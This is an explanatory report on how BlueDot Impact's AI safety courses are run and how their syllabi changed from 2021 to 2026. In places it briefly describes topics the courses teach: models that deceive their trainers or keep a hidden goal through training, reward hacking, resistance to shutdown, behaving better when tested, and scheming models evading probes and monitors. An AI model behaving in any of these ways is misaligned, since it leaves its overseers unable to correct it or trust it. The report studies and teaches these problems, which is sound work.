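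Some people leave their jobs. One participant in 2021 already intended to leave, and said that having a regular time to think about AI safety made it easier to plan the exit. Another left before the course, hoping to find AI safety work after a study break that included it. On BlueDot Impact's podcast, *BlueDot Stories*, an engineer named Milos describes stepping down as a chief executive and using the courses to move into AI safety. BlueDot chose to feature him, so his story is unlikely to be typical.

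People who are ready to change careers can now apply to BlueDot Impact for a Career Transition Grant of $20,000 to $200,000, which makes a quick move less risky. For someone undecided, a part-time course is still a less risky way to find out whether they want to move. One participant in 2021 had been considering AI safety on and off for five years, and realised during the course that it wasn't the right career for them, at least for now.

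## What happens in a discussion group, and what do people learn?

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) contains a timetable for each weekly meeting of the March 2024 alignment course. The second meeting, an introduction to AI safety, is typical. It lasts an hour and 50 minutes on Zoom, and everyone types notes into a shared Google document.

### One session, step by step

Before the meeting, participants spend two to three hours on readings and written exercises. For one exercise, each person researches a case in which an AI system did something its developers didn't want, and classifies the failure as outer or inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means the developers gave the system a goal that didn't match what they wanted, while inner misalignment means the system learned a different goal from the one they gave it.

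Participants spend the first five minutes of the meeting silently writing down questions they still have about the readings. They then spend two minutes reading and commenting on each other's questions, and eight minutes discussing the main ones.

Next, they vote on six statements, including "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and "AIs will compete with humans for resources". BlueDot encourages them to vote on instinct. In pairs, they then spend ten minutes finding out where they voted differently and which underlying beliefs explain the difference. Finally, the whole cohort talks for 15 minutes, and everyone writes down one takeaway.

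After a short break, the facilitator pairs participants who researched different case studies so they can teach them to each other. One person explains their case for seven minutes without notes, and the other asks questions until they can explain it from memory. Then they swap. BlueDot bans notes because of the testing effect: people remember material better when they practise recalling it. When the cohort comes back together, the facilitator picks two to four people to present the case they have just learned, and the person who taught it confirms or corrects the summary.

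The last 15 minutes are for takeaways, feedback to the organisers and plans for the following week.

The timetable allows about 49 minutes for whole-group discussion, 24 for work in pairs and 20 for reading and writing alone. If everyone in a cohort of eight spoke for an equal time, each person would have about six minutes in the group discussion and twelve in pairs. The facilitator is scheduled to explain material for only two minutes.

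### The flipped classroom

BlueDot Impact's courses are flipped. Participants study the material beforehand and use the meeting to apply it, with other people there to correct them, whereas in a conventional class a teacher explains new material and students practise using it at home. One participant told BlueDot that studying at their own pace had helped them take the course with a disability. Another found it hard to speak and type in the shared document at the same time because of their disability.

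Activities vary from week to week. In the first session, participants role-play a crisis in which a fictional company is about to release an AI system that can do many remote jobs cheaply, and they are the only outsiders who know. They have 12 minutes to agree on a plan for the 24 hours they have to act in the scenario. The facilitator then announces that North Korea has stolen the model, and they have to reconsider their plan. Some participants doubted that the scenario was realistic, so BlueDot revised it.

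The third session covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Participants arrive with a plan for using RLHF to build an assistant that follows Wikipedia's style guide. In pairs, they work out what they would do without experts on the 50,000-word guide. Later they try to make a real chatbot show one of RLHF's known problems, such as inventing facts or repeating the user's opinions back to them. By March 2024, BlueDot had reproduced eight of the ten problems on its list with ChatGPT 3.5. Some of the people it interviewed said working with real models had helped them remember the concepts.

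In 2021, the homework wasn't linked this closely to the meeting. Participants in that year's summer round generally skipped the exercises or got little out of them, because facilitators never asked about them. In the 2024 format, someone who hasn't researched a case has nothing to teach. Jones found that people liked this pressure to prepare and that the teaching activities were consistently among their favourites.

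However, one person's poor preparation also affects their partner. One interviewee disliked the teaching activity because other people hadn't researched their cases very deeply or had picked the same case. A facilitator whose advice appears on BlueDot Impact's blog used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but found this was still disruptive and they often turned up unprepared again. The facilitator now reminds everyone two days ahead and asks anyone who hasn't prepared to join another session.

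### What facilitators do

Participants in the June 2024 round described good facilitators in similar ways. These facilitators gave people time to think, drew in anyone who had been quiet for a while and summarised what people had said so that others could follow. They let good discussions run over a little and cut poor ones short. They also pushed people to think critically. If someone repeated an AI company's position, a facilitator might ask whether they thought it was true.

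Jones concluded that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking why it might fail or whether it was useful. The voting activity worked less well when everyone agreed, so BlueDot tried different statements during the week. Participants in small cohorts usually wanted more time as a whole group, and those in large cohorts wanted more time in pairs.

BlueDot gives facilitators the timetable and trains them to use it. In 2021 the training was a one-hour workshop in which they practised handling a difficult discussion. By early 2023 it had grown to two 90-minute sessions, according to *What we learned from training EA community members*. AI Safety Fundamentals' undated page *Why facilitate?* describes two weeks of training at four hours a week, all of it on leading discussions rather than AI safety. Facilitators needed to know the curriculum already and to have worked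 in a relevant area, such as machine learning research or public policy.

### Recruitment and pay

In early 2022, the stipend for facilitators was optional, and they could donate it instead. BlueDot later paid them per session, and then began hiring people to lead many cohorts at once.

| Date | Role | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Facilitator | £800 for the round, optional |
| Undated, before 2026 | Facilitator | £80 per discussion session; £1,180 for a full round with one cohort |
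| From January 2025 | Teaching Fellow with 5 to 10 cohorts | £4,940 for five cohorts |
| Undated, for the current courses | Facilitator | $250 per session; $150 per session for each extra cohort |

The £80 rate works out to £16 an hour, because AI Safety Fundamentals expected each discussion week to take five hours: two to refresh the facilitator's knowledge, two for the meeting and one for everything else. The same page gives an estimate of £27 to £40 an hour, based on earlier facilitators' own data, which would mean they spent only two to three hours on a session, including the meeting. At £40 an hour, the meeting would leave no time for preparation, which is believable only for someone leading the same session several times in a week.

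In mid-2024, BlueDot created a teaching fellow job for people willing to lead discussion groups. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* advertised 16 weeks of remote work at 15 to 30 hours a week, which could become a year-round position because BlueDot aimed to run its courses back to back. Fellows on the January 2025 governance course led five to ten cohorts each, at two to three hours per cohort per week, according to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* describes a short application form followed by a 30-minute interview, in which applicants led a practice session while the interviewers played the participants.

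A fellow who teaches inner misalignment ten times in a week will probably hear every common misunderstanding of it, but also has to get to know as many as 80 participants.

BlueDot recruits facilitators for its current courses year-round from almost anywhere in the world. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, an advert on a New Zealand job board, offers $250 per session, or $50 an hour for three hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion. Leading one cohort through AGI Strategy pays $1,250, and each extra cohort adds $750. Technical AI Safety has one more session and pays $1,500 for the first cohort. Experienced people can also lead an official cohort in their own city at the normal rate, but BlueDot selects the participants and won't run the cohort if too few local applicants are good enough.

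In return, BlueDot now expects more of facilitators, who must have direct experience in the field and know far more than the curriculum covers. It doesn't want people who prefer lecturing or who see the job as "low-effort passive income". It also wants facilitators to look out for exceptional participants and help them into jobs. It pays another $250 for individual mentoring equivalent to one session.

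Participants in 2024 said they were more willing to risk a wrong answer because the meetings felt comfortable and little was at stake. Someone who knows that the facilitator is scouting for talent may be less candid, and slower to admit that they didn't understand the reading. But a facilitator with good contacts is more useful to someone changing careers.

### What participants say they gain

After the March 2024 round, BlueDot asked everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out early, what they had found most valuable. Of those who replied, 63% mentioned the readings and exercises, 50% the group discussions, 24% contact with other participants and 20% the facilitators. Jones doesn't say how many people replied. The question was open-ended, so people who didn't mention the discussions may still have valued them.

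Many participants said they valued the discussions because trying to explain an idea showed them they didn't understand it as well as they thought. One compared the readings to vocabulary lists and the meetings to speaking the language. Most of the people BlueDot interviewed during the June round's project phase said learning in a group had kept them going. Almost all had finished the required reading each week, often because they felt they owed it to their cohort or to BlueDot's staff. None of these interviewees had dropped out, so they were probably more conscientious than the other participants.

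In the meetings, people also corrected mistakes they had picked up while studying alone. Most interviewees had asked an AI model to explain difficult papers in simpler language. The model sometimes made things up, particularly if they hadn't given it the paper, and they found out only when they discussed the topic with their cohort.

One interviewee had already worked through an older version of the curriculum alone and had quite a lot of experience in AI safety. They regretted not starting with the facilitated course. This is some evidence that the meetings offer something beyond the readings, though it comes from a single person.

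### Where the groups struggle

Pair work is least useful when neither person knows the answer. Participants reported this problem with the most technical topics, especially RLHF and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. BlueDot had anticipated this and, in the March plans, told facilitators to visit the pairs and form groups of three if necessary, but a facilitator can visit only one of the four virtual rooms at a time.

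BlueDot tries to group people with similar knowledge, but the material still doesn't suit everyone. In March, almost all the very low ratings for readings came from people who found the readings too easy or too hard, in roughly equal numbers. Jones took the even split as a sign that the level was about right, and noted that there were few such ratings. But he would see the same split if the course were serving two groups of people who needed different readings, and some participants in less technical cohorts did find the interpretability papers hard.

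A couple of people in the June round found the activities repetitive by the end. They had a point, since the fourth session in the March plans repeats the second session's teaching exercise almost word for word, with research proposals in place of case studies. Jones kept the repeated activities because he thought they taught the concepts very well and few people had complained.

Shrinking cohorts are harder to fix. A cohort with three regulars can make only one pair, and its members soon have no one new to disagree with. One interviewee was disappointed when their cohort got smaller. Discussions also depended heavily on who was left. Some cohorts were lively and swapped extra reading, while in others people were reluctant to answer and sometimes ignored the instructions.

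### How much people learn

About eight weeks after participants in the June round studied RLHF, BlueDot asked some of them to explain it. Most gave an accurate but slightly vague answer. They knew that developers start with a model trained on internet text, ask people to judge its responses and use those judgements to train it to give more of the responses people like. They also understood that this can go wrong because people often prefer answers that flatter them or merely look correct.

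Few could explain how the judgements change the model. The full answer BlueDot was hoping for starts with people comparing several responses to the same prompt. Many of these comparisons together give each response a score, much as chess results produce a player's rating. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores. They then train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much at once.

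A vague understanding of RLHF may be enough for a policy analyst to follow a debate, but someone who wants to do technical research would need the details. It is also unclear how much of this knowledge came from the course, because some participants had technical backgrounds and BlueDot doesn't report asking them to explain RLHF before they started.

Jones based his review of the June round on these interviews and on exercises, projects and facilitators' impressions. He thought participants had picked up knowledge very well, but he calls this judgement subjective and reports no test of the same people before and after the course. The June round included comprehension questions, which participants marked themselves. Asking the same questions in the first week would have given BlueDot a rough measure of progress. RAISE, by contrast, had tried to study its course's effect.

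Jones rated the course's work on critical thinking, clear writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones as "okay, but not excellent". He thought most people had gone from poor to okay at judging research ideas. The project ratings offer some support, as BlueDot rated 56% of the projects submitted in June as high-quality, up from 42% in March. Between the two rounds, however, it had hired new judges, given participants templates and publicised the marking criteria earlier. The projects probably did get better, but it's hard to tell whether the ratings rose because of greater skill, better instructions or more generous judges.

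He gave motivation the same rating. He thought participants often failed to grasp how serious catastrophic risks were, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should care about. This rating therefore partly measures whether people came to agree with BlueDot, and someone who understood every argument in the course but rejected some of them could count as poorly motivated. In the interviews, equal numbers of participants complained that the course spent too much time on long-term risks and that it spent too little. Some of those who wanted less thought these risks sounded like science fiction.

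## How has the alignment course changed since 2021?

In 2021 the alignment course dealt mostly with AI systems that did not exist yet and the goals they might develop. The current version deals mostly with testing and securing models that companies have already built. BlueDot Impact now calls the course Technical AI Safety.

| Week | Ngo's list, late 2021 | March 2024 | June 2024 | Technical AI Safety, 2026 |
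|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | none | none |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | AI and the years ahead | The technical challenge with AI |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | What is AI safety? | What is AI alignment? | Training safer models |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Detecting danger |
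| 4 | Learning from humans | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Mechanistic interpretability | Robustness, unlearning and control | Minimising harm |
| 6 | Other paradigms for safety work | Technical governance | Mechanistic interpretability | Start contributing |
| 7 | AI governance | Contributing to AI alignment | Technical governance | none |
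| 8 | none | none | Contributing to AI safety | none |
| Project | about four weeks | four weeks | four weeks | separate course |

### Ngo's reading list

The first half of Ngo's list explained why AGI might be dangerous, and the second half covered proposed solutions. In the first week, participants read a forecast based on how much computing power it would take to train a neural network as large as a human brain. According to the forecast, which was very uncertain, training one would probably be feasible within four decades.

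The second week introduced outer alignment (giving a system the right goal) and inner alignment (making sure it learns that goal). Participants also read the philosopher Nick Bostrom on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AGI with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running and gather resources. In the third week they read how such systems might cause a catastrophe, including by deceiving the people who train them.

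Week four covered four ways of training AI on human data. A system can copy what people do, learn from their judgements of its behaviour, infer their goals from their actions, or work with a person while learning what that person wants.

Week five covered what researchers now call scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too complicated for people to check directly. One approach splits such a task into parts that people can check. In another, called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

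Ngo split the sixth week between interpretability and agent foundations, with about an hour of reading on each. Agent foundations is an attempt to describe mathematically how an AI system relates to the world it acts in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, developed this approach.

After the summer 2021 round, participants told the organisers that the texts were abstract. Some were still confused about debate and about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. Ngo kept both topics when he revised the list later that year.

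Ngo changed individual readings when people objected. One early participant pointed out that the new core readings for week two assumed AGI would pursue large-scale goals. The participant had assumed this too, until a reading in the earlier version questioned it. Ngo agreed that participants should think about the question, but he wasn't completely happy with any existing text on it. He eventually chose part of a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith.

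### The 2023 redesign

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* spent a week each on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Reward misspecification means rewarding a system for something other than what its developers want. Goal misgeneralisation means a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behaviour in new situations. These topics overlap heavily with outer and inner alignment, but people can study them through examples without first mastering the theory of mesa-optimisers.

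Scalable oversight grew to two weeks, one on splitting up tasks and one on debate and similar techniques. Interpretability got its own week. In week seven, participants studied governance by default but could choose agent foundations instead, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes.

The redesign also introduced learning objectives. Another set of participant notes, *Key Concepts in AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, lists those for the first week. For example, participants had to describe the state of the art in machine learning and propose what a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

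Ngo's list already offered two exercises a week, and participants were supposed to pick one. The 2023 syllabus had a separate exercise section for nearly every unit. Both changes fit the complaints from 2021, since readers who know what they are meant to learn can find it more easily in an abstract text. BlueDot doesn't seem to have explained either change.

### March 2024

By March 2024, BlueDot Impact had replaced the four ways of learning from humans with a single session on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It summed up the session with the question "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" BlueDot gave no reason for dropping the other three methods, but by then companies were using RLHF to train the chatbots that participants used every day.

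The course combined outer and inner alignment into one session and cut scalable oversight back to one week. BlueDot taught policy in a separate course, so it narrowed the governance week to technical governance, meaning ways to measure and reduce the risks of releasing a model.

The course dropped agent foundations. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Jones listed it in a December 2024 article among several active research areas that an eight-week course had no room for. He suggested introductory reading on each.

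A few participants disliked the change of tone in the final sessions. One found the session on careers "out of touch and out of character" after such an educational course. About 1% of survey responses included this complaint. Jones replied that learning about careers counted as education, and that the course description made its purpose clear.

A more common request, made in 6% of responses, was for more technical content. BlueDot added optional technical exercises, but some participants in the next round still wanted more coding. The course was never meant to teach coding. Ngo had advised people who wanted programming or machine learning skills to take other courses, and AI Safety Fundamentals later gave the same advice for its *AI Alignment Course*.

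### June 2024

Before the June round, BlueDot removed the introductory week on machine learning. That week had readings and exercises but no discussion of them, and it coincided with the icebreaker meeting, so participants kept confusing the two. Staff moved the essential material into week one and made some of the rest optional.

They also added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. A robust model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to trick it. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, participants read about attacks that work on many models, even those trained to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model.

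BlueDot Impact said that participants had asked for robustness and unlearning, and that both could help prevent catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control. AI control had been part of the technical governance week, where it seemed slightly out of place. The new session also brought the learning phase to eight sessions, like most of BlueDot's other courses.

In his review of the round, Jones called the second session, *What is AI alignment?*, the weakest. It was the only session whose readings had an average rating of 4 out of 5 or lower. Some facilitators also said the course didn't make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed this session, whose learning objectives he found unclear. BlueDot had already improved it a little since March, and he planned larger changes for October.

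The interpretability session, *Unit 6* of BlueDot Impact's course, had the highest-rated readings but also drew the most complaints in the end-of-course feedback. It had two hours of required reading, including *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that perform a task together. Participants also read arguments for and against the claim that interpretability would make AI safer.

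Several people found this material very difficult, and some suggested spreading it over two sessions. The praise and the complaints may have come from different people, but someone could also enjoy a reading and still need another week to understand it.

### How BlueDot chooses and rates readings

Participants rate each reading out of 5 on the Course Hub and can add written comments. In March 2024, core readings received 6,118 ratings averaging 4.35, and 91% of these readings averaged above 4. All 8,400 ratings averaged 4.27, so the optional readings must have averaged just over 4. Among core materials, videos had the highest average, at 4.5.

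The lowest-rated items were an article about the chip company Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, both at 3.7. BlueDot removed the Nvidia article and asked the public for better introductions to interpretability. It kept readings on how to get feedback (3.8) and on trends in computing power (3.9) because it couldn't find better texts that taught the same points.

Jones considers higher ratings an improvement only if the readings still meet the session's learning objectives, which is sensible because a short, funny video could score well and teach very little. Only people who were still doing the reading rated the texts, so the later ratings leave out those who found the first few texts too difficult and dropped out. Most participants were also new to the subject, so they could judge whether a text was clear more easily than whether it was out of date or one-sided.

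BlueDot began writing its own introductions when it couldn't find good ones. It wrote one on scalable oversight for March 2024, and participants found it particularly useful for quickly understanding several methods. A couple of facilitators still thought the research papers in that session were too hard to read, and Jones said he would also like better papers. BlueDot wrote much more of its own material for the June round but, unlike RAISE, still used existing texts for most of the course.

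### The six-unit course

BlueDot Impact replaced the alignment course with Technical AI Safety when it redesigned all its courses in 2025. Applicants who lack the required machine learning basics can take BlueDot's two-hour AI Foundations course on their own.

The first unit still explains why alignment is difficult, but some of the evidence is new. In 2021, participants read about systems that had gamed their rewards in toy problems. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* now also has a reading on reward hacking by recent leading models, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. Such examples probably make the subject less abstract than it was in 2021.

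The second unit covers training, beginning with data filtering, which BlueDot Impact explains in another of its own introductions. In another reading, Anthropic describes using a classifier to score each document in the training data for harmfulness, removing documents above a certain score, and training a new model from scratch on the rest. Anthropic tested six ways of finding material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. BlueDot warns that filtering has limits, partly because even developers don't understand very well how models learn from data.

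Participants then study RLHF and its problems. The course spends much less time on scalable oversight than it did in 2023, when the topic took up more than three hours of reading over two weeks. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, it is now one of several topics in a 25-minute set of core readings. Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weaker model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one) are optional. BlueDot hasn't explained these cuts. Unpopularity is an unlikely reason, because many participants in March 2024 had enjoyed scalable oversight and interpretability most.

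Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's course covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. In one core reading, researchers ask whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or have received ambiguous instructions. Participants then choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour studying how that company tests its models.

The fourth unit, on interpretability, has about 95 minutes of core reading, down from two hours in 2024. BlueDot divided it into an introduction and a practical part but kept it to one week. *Zoom In* is no longer on the list, and two other texts from 2024 are now optional. These changes probably make the unit easier for people who struggled with the older version.

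In the practical part, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* introduces probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that, for example, it is making up an answer. Participants also read about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. One participant's summary of the 2025 course describes probes for deception that scored between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The participant's main lesson was that detection is still fundamentally difficult because a scheming AI tries to hide its aims.

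A software engineer reports in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that this unit changed what they were working on. They had done some reading before the course but had never seriously engaged with several parts of the field, including evaluations. Afterwards they started their own project on circuits.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* begins with AI control and filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Participants then read about coups, pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence by handing over decisions to AI. In an exercise called "Break the kill chain", they trace the steps that could lead to such a disaster and look for places to stop it. The sixth unit is about careers, and participants write a one-page plan.

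The fifth unit partly fixes the weak coverage of catastrophic risks in 2024, but it comes late in the course. A reading that makes the general case that AI could defeat humanity is core in BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course but optional in Technical AI Safety. People who skip AGI Strategy may therefore spend several weeks on safety techniques before they learn much about the disasters those techniques are supposed to prevent.

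The material can also take longer than the planned two to three hours. The times BlueDot Impact gives for the three parts of unit two add up to 3 hours 25 minutes.

### How up to date is it?

The evaluations unit has the most recent material. According to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, participants who choose Anthropic read the system cards (company reports on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Both cards date from the first half of 2026.

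The training unit relies more on work from 2025, including Anthropic's article on data filtering. Another core reading is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which argues that monitoring and restricting access can reduce harm even if a model is misaligned. Most of the newer research in the interpretability and harm units is also from 2025.

Some training methods have changed since then. In 2026, Anthropic reported that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour could work better than only showing it examples, and that doing both seemed to work best. It trains its Claude models on documents that reflect its "constitution" (a statement of how Claude should behave), good answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning tasks.

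No reading in unit two seems to cover this combination. The closest is an optional paper on Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against written principles. A participant who does only the required reading will understand RLHF and its problems, but may have an outdated idea of how companies train their models.

MAIA, an AI alignment student group at MIT, also teaches evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. BlueDot's evaluations unit has no core reading specifically about this. Adding one would be useful because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in normal use.

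BlueDot Impact revises its courses often. Between March and June 2024, it replaced several readings and updated exercises to reflect three months of progress in the field, and it planned further changes from week to week. The order of topics in its Technical AI Safety course has also changed. One version of the syllabus put interpretability before evaluations, and the May 2026 outline reverses them.

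Staff have revised the time estimates too. BlueDot Impact gives 15 minutes for three readings on RLHF in one version of unit two and 35 minutes in another. The longer estimate is probably the later one, because it comes from a version that matches the May 2026 outline.

Other groups don't necessarily adopt these changes. In autumn 2025, TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, was still using a near-copy of the eight-week alignment syllabus.

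### Do the techniques address the fundamental problem?

One facilitator on the June 2024 course suggested that the techniques it taught did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems underlying alignment. Jones reported this criticism without giving the facilitator's reasons or responding to it directly.

The argument may have been that RLHF and scalable oversight give developers better ways to judge a model's behaviour, but could still leave it with the wrong goal. If a model with the wrong goal understood that bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it, it could behave well throughout training and keep that goal. Better feedback would then improve its answers without changing that goal. Developers might still find the bad goal with interpretability tools, but they would also need to know how to give the model a good one.

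Someone who accepts this argument would want more theory about what goals are and how training produces them. Agent foundations was the closest topic on Ngo's list. Jones left it out, explaining that an eight-week course had no room for it. That is a fair practical reason, but it doesn't show that the remaining techniques are enough.

One reading in the current interpretability unit gives a better reply. In it, Robert Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, interviews Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of his field is "probably dead", because researchers won't learn to understand AI deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to release human-level systems. He believes no single approach will guarantee alignment, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. BlueDot Impact bases its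 range of courses on the same idea.

This reply depends on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions will get past both, but if they share the same blind spot, as many as 10% could. A model that was hiding its aims would look for such blind spots, so the facilitator's objection still has some force.

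The current course at least includes more criticism of the techniques it teaches. The required readings include one on the problems with RLHF and, in Unit 4 of BlueDot Impact's course, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The course still has no unit on the theory behind alignment, so anyone who agrees with the facilitator will have to study it separately. Jones's list of omitted topics is a reasonable place to start.

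## How did the governance and strategy courses develop?

AI governance was first taught as a short alternative to the last three weeks of the summer 2021 course. Only three of that round's 28 facilitators specialised in governance. One participant complained that a research agenda on the reading list seemed to repeat intuitions and open questions instead of conveying knowledge.

When BlueDot Impact redesigned its governance course in 2023, 11 of the 13 core readings in the three weeks on policy dated from 2022 or later, because the organisers had little older material to assign.

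### A separate course

The organisers prepared a full governance curriculum for 2022 with help from governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. *AI Governance Fundamentals Curriculum and Application*, which announced the course, said that no existing introduction could give large numbers of people breadth, depth, accountability and career information. The course took two to four hours a week for 11 weeks, including a four-week project. The organiser who announced it later deleted the outline from the announcement because most of it was out of date.

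One reading for week four came from Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance*, which divides the subject into three areas. The first covers what goes into building AI and what it makes possible, the second covers the politics between companies, governments and the public, and the third covers what institutions would ideally govern the change to advanced AI. Dafoe set out questions for researchers, so a civil servant would have found few policies to recommend.

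### The 2023 redesign

BlueDot ran the redesigned course from July to September 2023. Participants spent three weeks on how AI works and why it might be dangerous, and the next three on policy. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* explains how the three policy weeks fit together.

Week four covered standards and regulation. For example, a government could require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect those models from theft. But such rules don't bind developers in countries that choose not to regulate, and the next two weeks dealt with this gap.

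In week five, participants studied non-proliferation. The idea was that a "cautious coalition" of countries would stay ahead in AI and use its lead to reduce the risks. It could do this by restricting exports of advanced chips, improving information security and using immigration policy to attract skilled people. In week six, they studied how to persuade more countries to join the coalition through treaties. Countries would need to check each other's compliance without revealing their own secrets.

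Much of this depended on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. In *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds, a participant, published a reading list that includes introductions to AI chips and compute governance, and a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring compute. Chips are useful to regulators because officials can count physical objects and stop them at a border more easily than software.

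The two international approaches can conflict. A country that can't buy chips because of export controls may be less willing to sign a treaty with the governments that imposed them.

Participants spent week seven on other proposals, including slowing AI down immediately and a "CERN for AI", a joint international project modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva. They also read all of Dafoe's agenda, which was by then one item among several. The final week was about careers. BlueDot told participants that there was "much uncertainty and debate" about all these issues.

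Reynolds credits 11 of the 40 core readings to BlueDot or its course site, including introductions to safety standards, AI chips and international cooperation. BlueDot probably had to write these introductions because few others existed, but writing them also gave it more influence over how newcomers first understood the subject.

### Government documents and projects in 2024

In the April and August 2024 rounds, the course covered how AI interacts with biosecurity, cybersecurity and defence, and the risk that people lose control over important decisions. AI Safety Fundamentals aimed the course mainly at people who work on policy and discouraged anyone who wanted to learn how to use AI safely in their own business from taking it.

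The readings moved closer to practical politics. The eight core weeks in 2023 contained no government documents, but by 2024 the readings recorded for BlueDot Impact's podcast *AI Safety Fundamentals* included an AI policy plan from a bipartisan group of US senators. Another BlueDot Impact recording was of a guide for British policymakers. The guide matched policies to three stages in the life of an AI system, from design and testing to its long-term spread through society, and argued for intervening at the stage where a risk first arises.

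Participants then worked on a project for four weeks. In *AI Governance Projects*, Drago (2024) told them to choose one narrow idea and produce something they could share. BlueDot discouraged them from using the time to plan their next career move. Judges marked each project from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and quality of research. Prizes of £200 each went to the best policy design, technical project, explainer and interactive piece, and to three other outstanding projects.

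BlueDot Impact doesn't appear to have published a review of its April 2024 governance round. Its *Blog* index, which runs to October 2024, includes a review of the March alignment round, but the only article specifically about governance is on advertising. There appear to be no public reading ratings or survey results for governance like those Jones published for alignment.

### Five-day courses

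BlueDot also began teaching shorter courses. Its 2024 introductory course, Intro to Transformative AI, covered how the technology works, its possible benefits and its risks. Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. BlueDot's LessWrong advert, *5 Day Intro to Transformative AI Course*, promised participants enough context and contacts to start contributing to AI safety.

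People who had taken the introduction, or already knew the material, could go on to a five-day governance course. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* lists six rounds in January and February 2025. The course was for policy professionals who suddenly faced questions about AI, technical people changing careers, and students who had already studied governance. Participants looked at the rules that governments and leading AI companies had adopted, then at the main policy debates.

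BlueDot said this course cost about £600 per participant to run, the same figure it gave for the 12-week version. A five-day course should cost less, so BlueDot probably reused an average across all its courses.

With these short courses, BlueDot had begun to separate the introduction from the specialist material. It continued to update the long governance course until April 2025, and BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* still summarised it using the 2023 outline of risks, standards and regulation, and foreign policy, which had lasted for almost two years.

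### The 2025 redesign

BlueDot Impact says it was prompted to redesign all its courses by o3, an early reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and o3's results in coding, maths and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff decided that progress wasn't going to slow down and that their courses didn't cover enough.

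They read published work on AI safety strategy and interviewed more than 50 experts. They asked how soon AI could pose major risks, how quickly its most advanced abilities would reach bad actors, and whether it would help attackers more than defenders. They also asked what it would cost to keep AI under control and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

The experts suggested very different strategies, depending on what they feared most. Those particularly worried about bad actors suggested that governments should control who trains and deploys AI. Those mainly worried about concentration of power suggested leaving training decentralised and making society better able to cope with attacks.

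BlueDot didn't choose between them. It adopted defence in depth, an approach that engineers use for nuclear reactors. A reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safes on its control rods, so a single failure shouldn't cause a disaster. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI:

- prevent unsafe actors from training dangerous models
- detect what models can do before they cause harm
- constrain models that have dangerous abilities
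- withstand attacks and accidents that still happen
- adapt society to AGI

BlueDot acknowledged that people would disagree fiercely about what counts as dangerous, and that heavy-handed rules have real drawbacks. It also said it didn't know which layers of defense would work, so it wanted to train people for all of them, including treaty negotiators, chip security experts and economists. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but a single cause could weaken several layers at once, as with technical safeguards. For example, a government racing to build AGI might both reject a treaty and exempt its own developers from safety tests.

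BlueDot Impact planned a two-hour introduction, four main courses (AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Technical AI Safety and Defensive Engineering) and advanced programmes. By July 2026, it listed the first three main courses but had a biosecurity course instead of Defensive Engineering. It recommended AGI Strategy as the starting point for people from any background.

### Two versions of AGI Strategy

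BlueDot Impact changed its AGI Strategy course considerably between April and September 2026, though the outlines from both months have five units.

| Unit | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | The Race to AGI, with a lesson on the Hugging Face incident |
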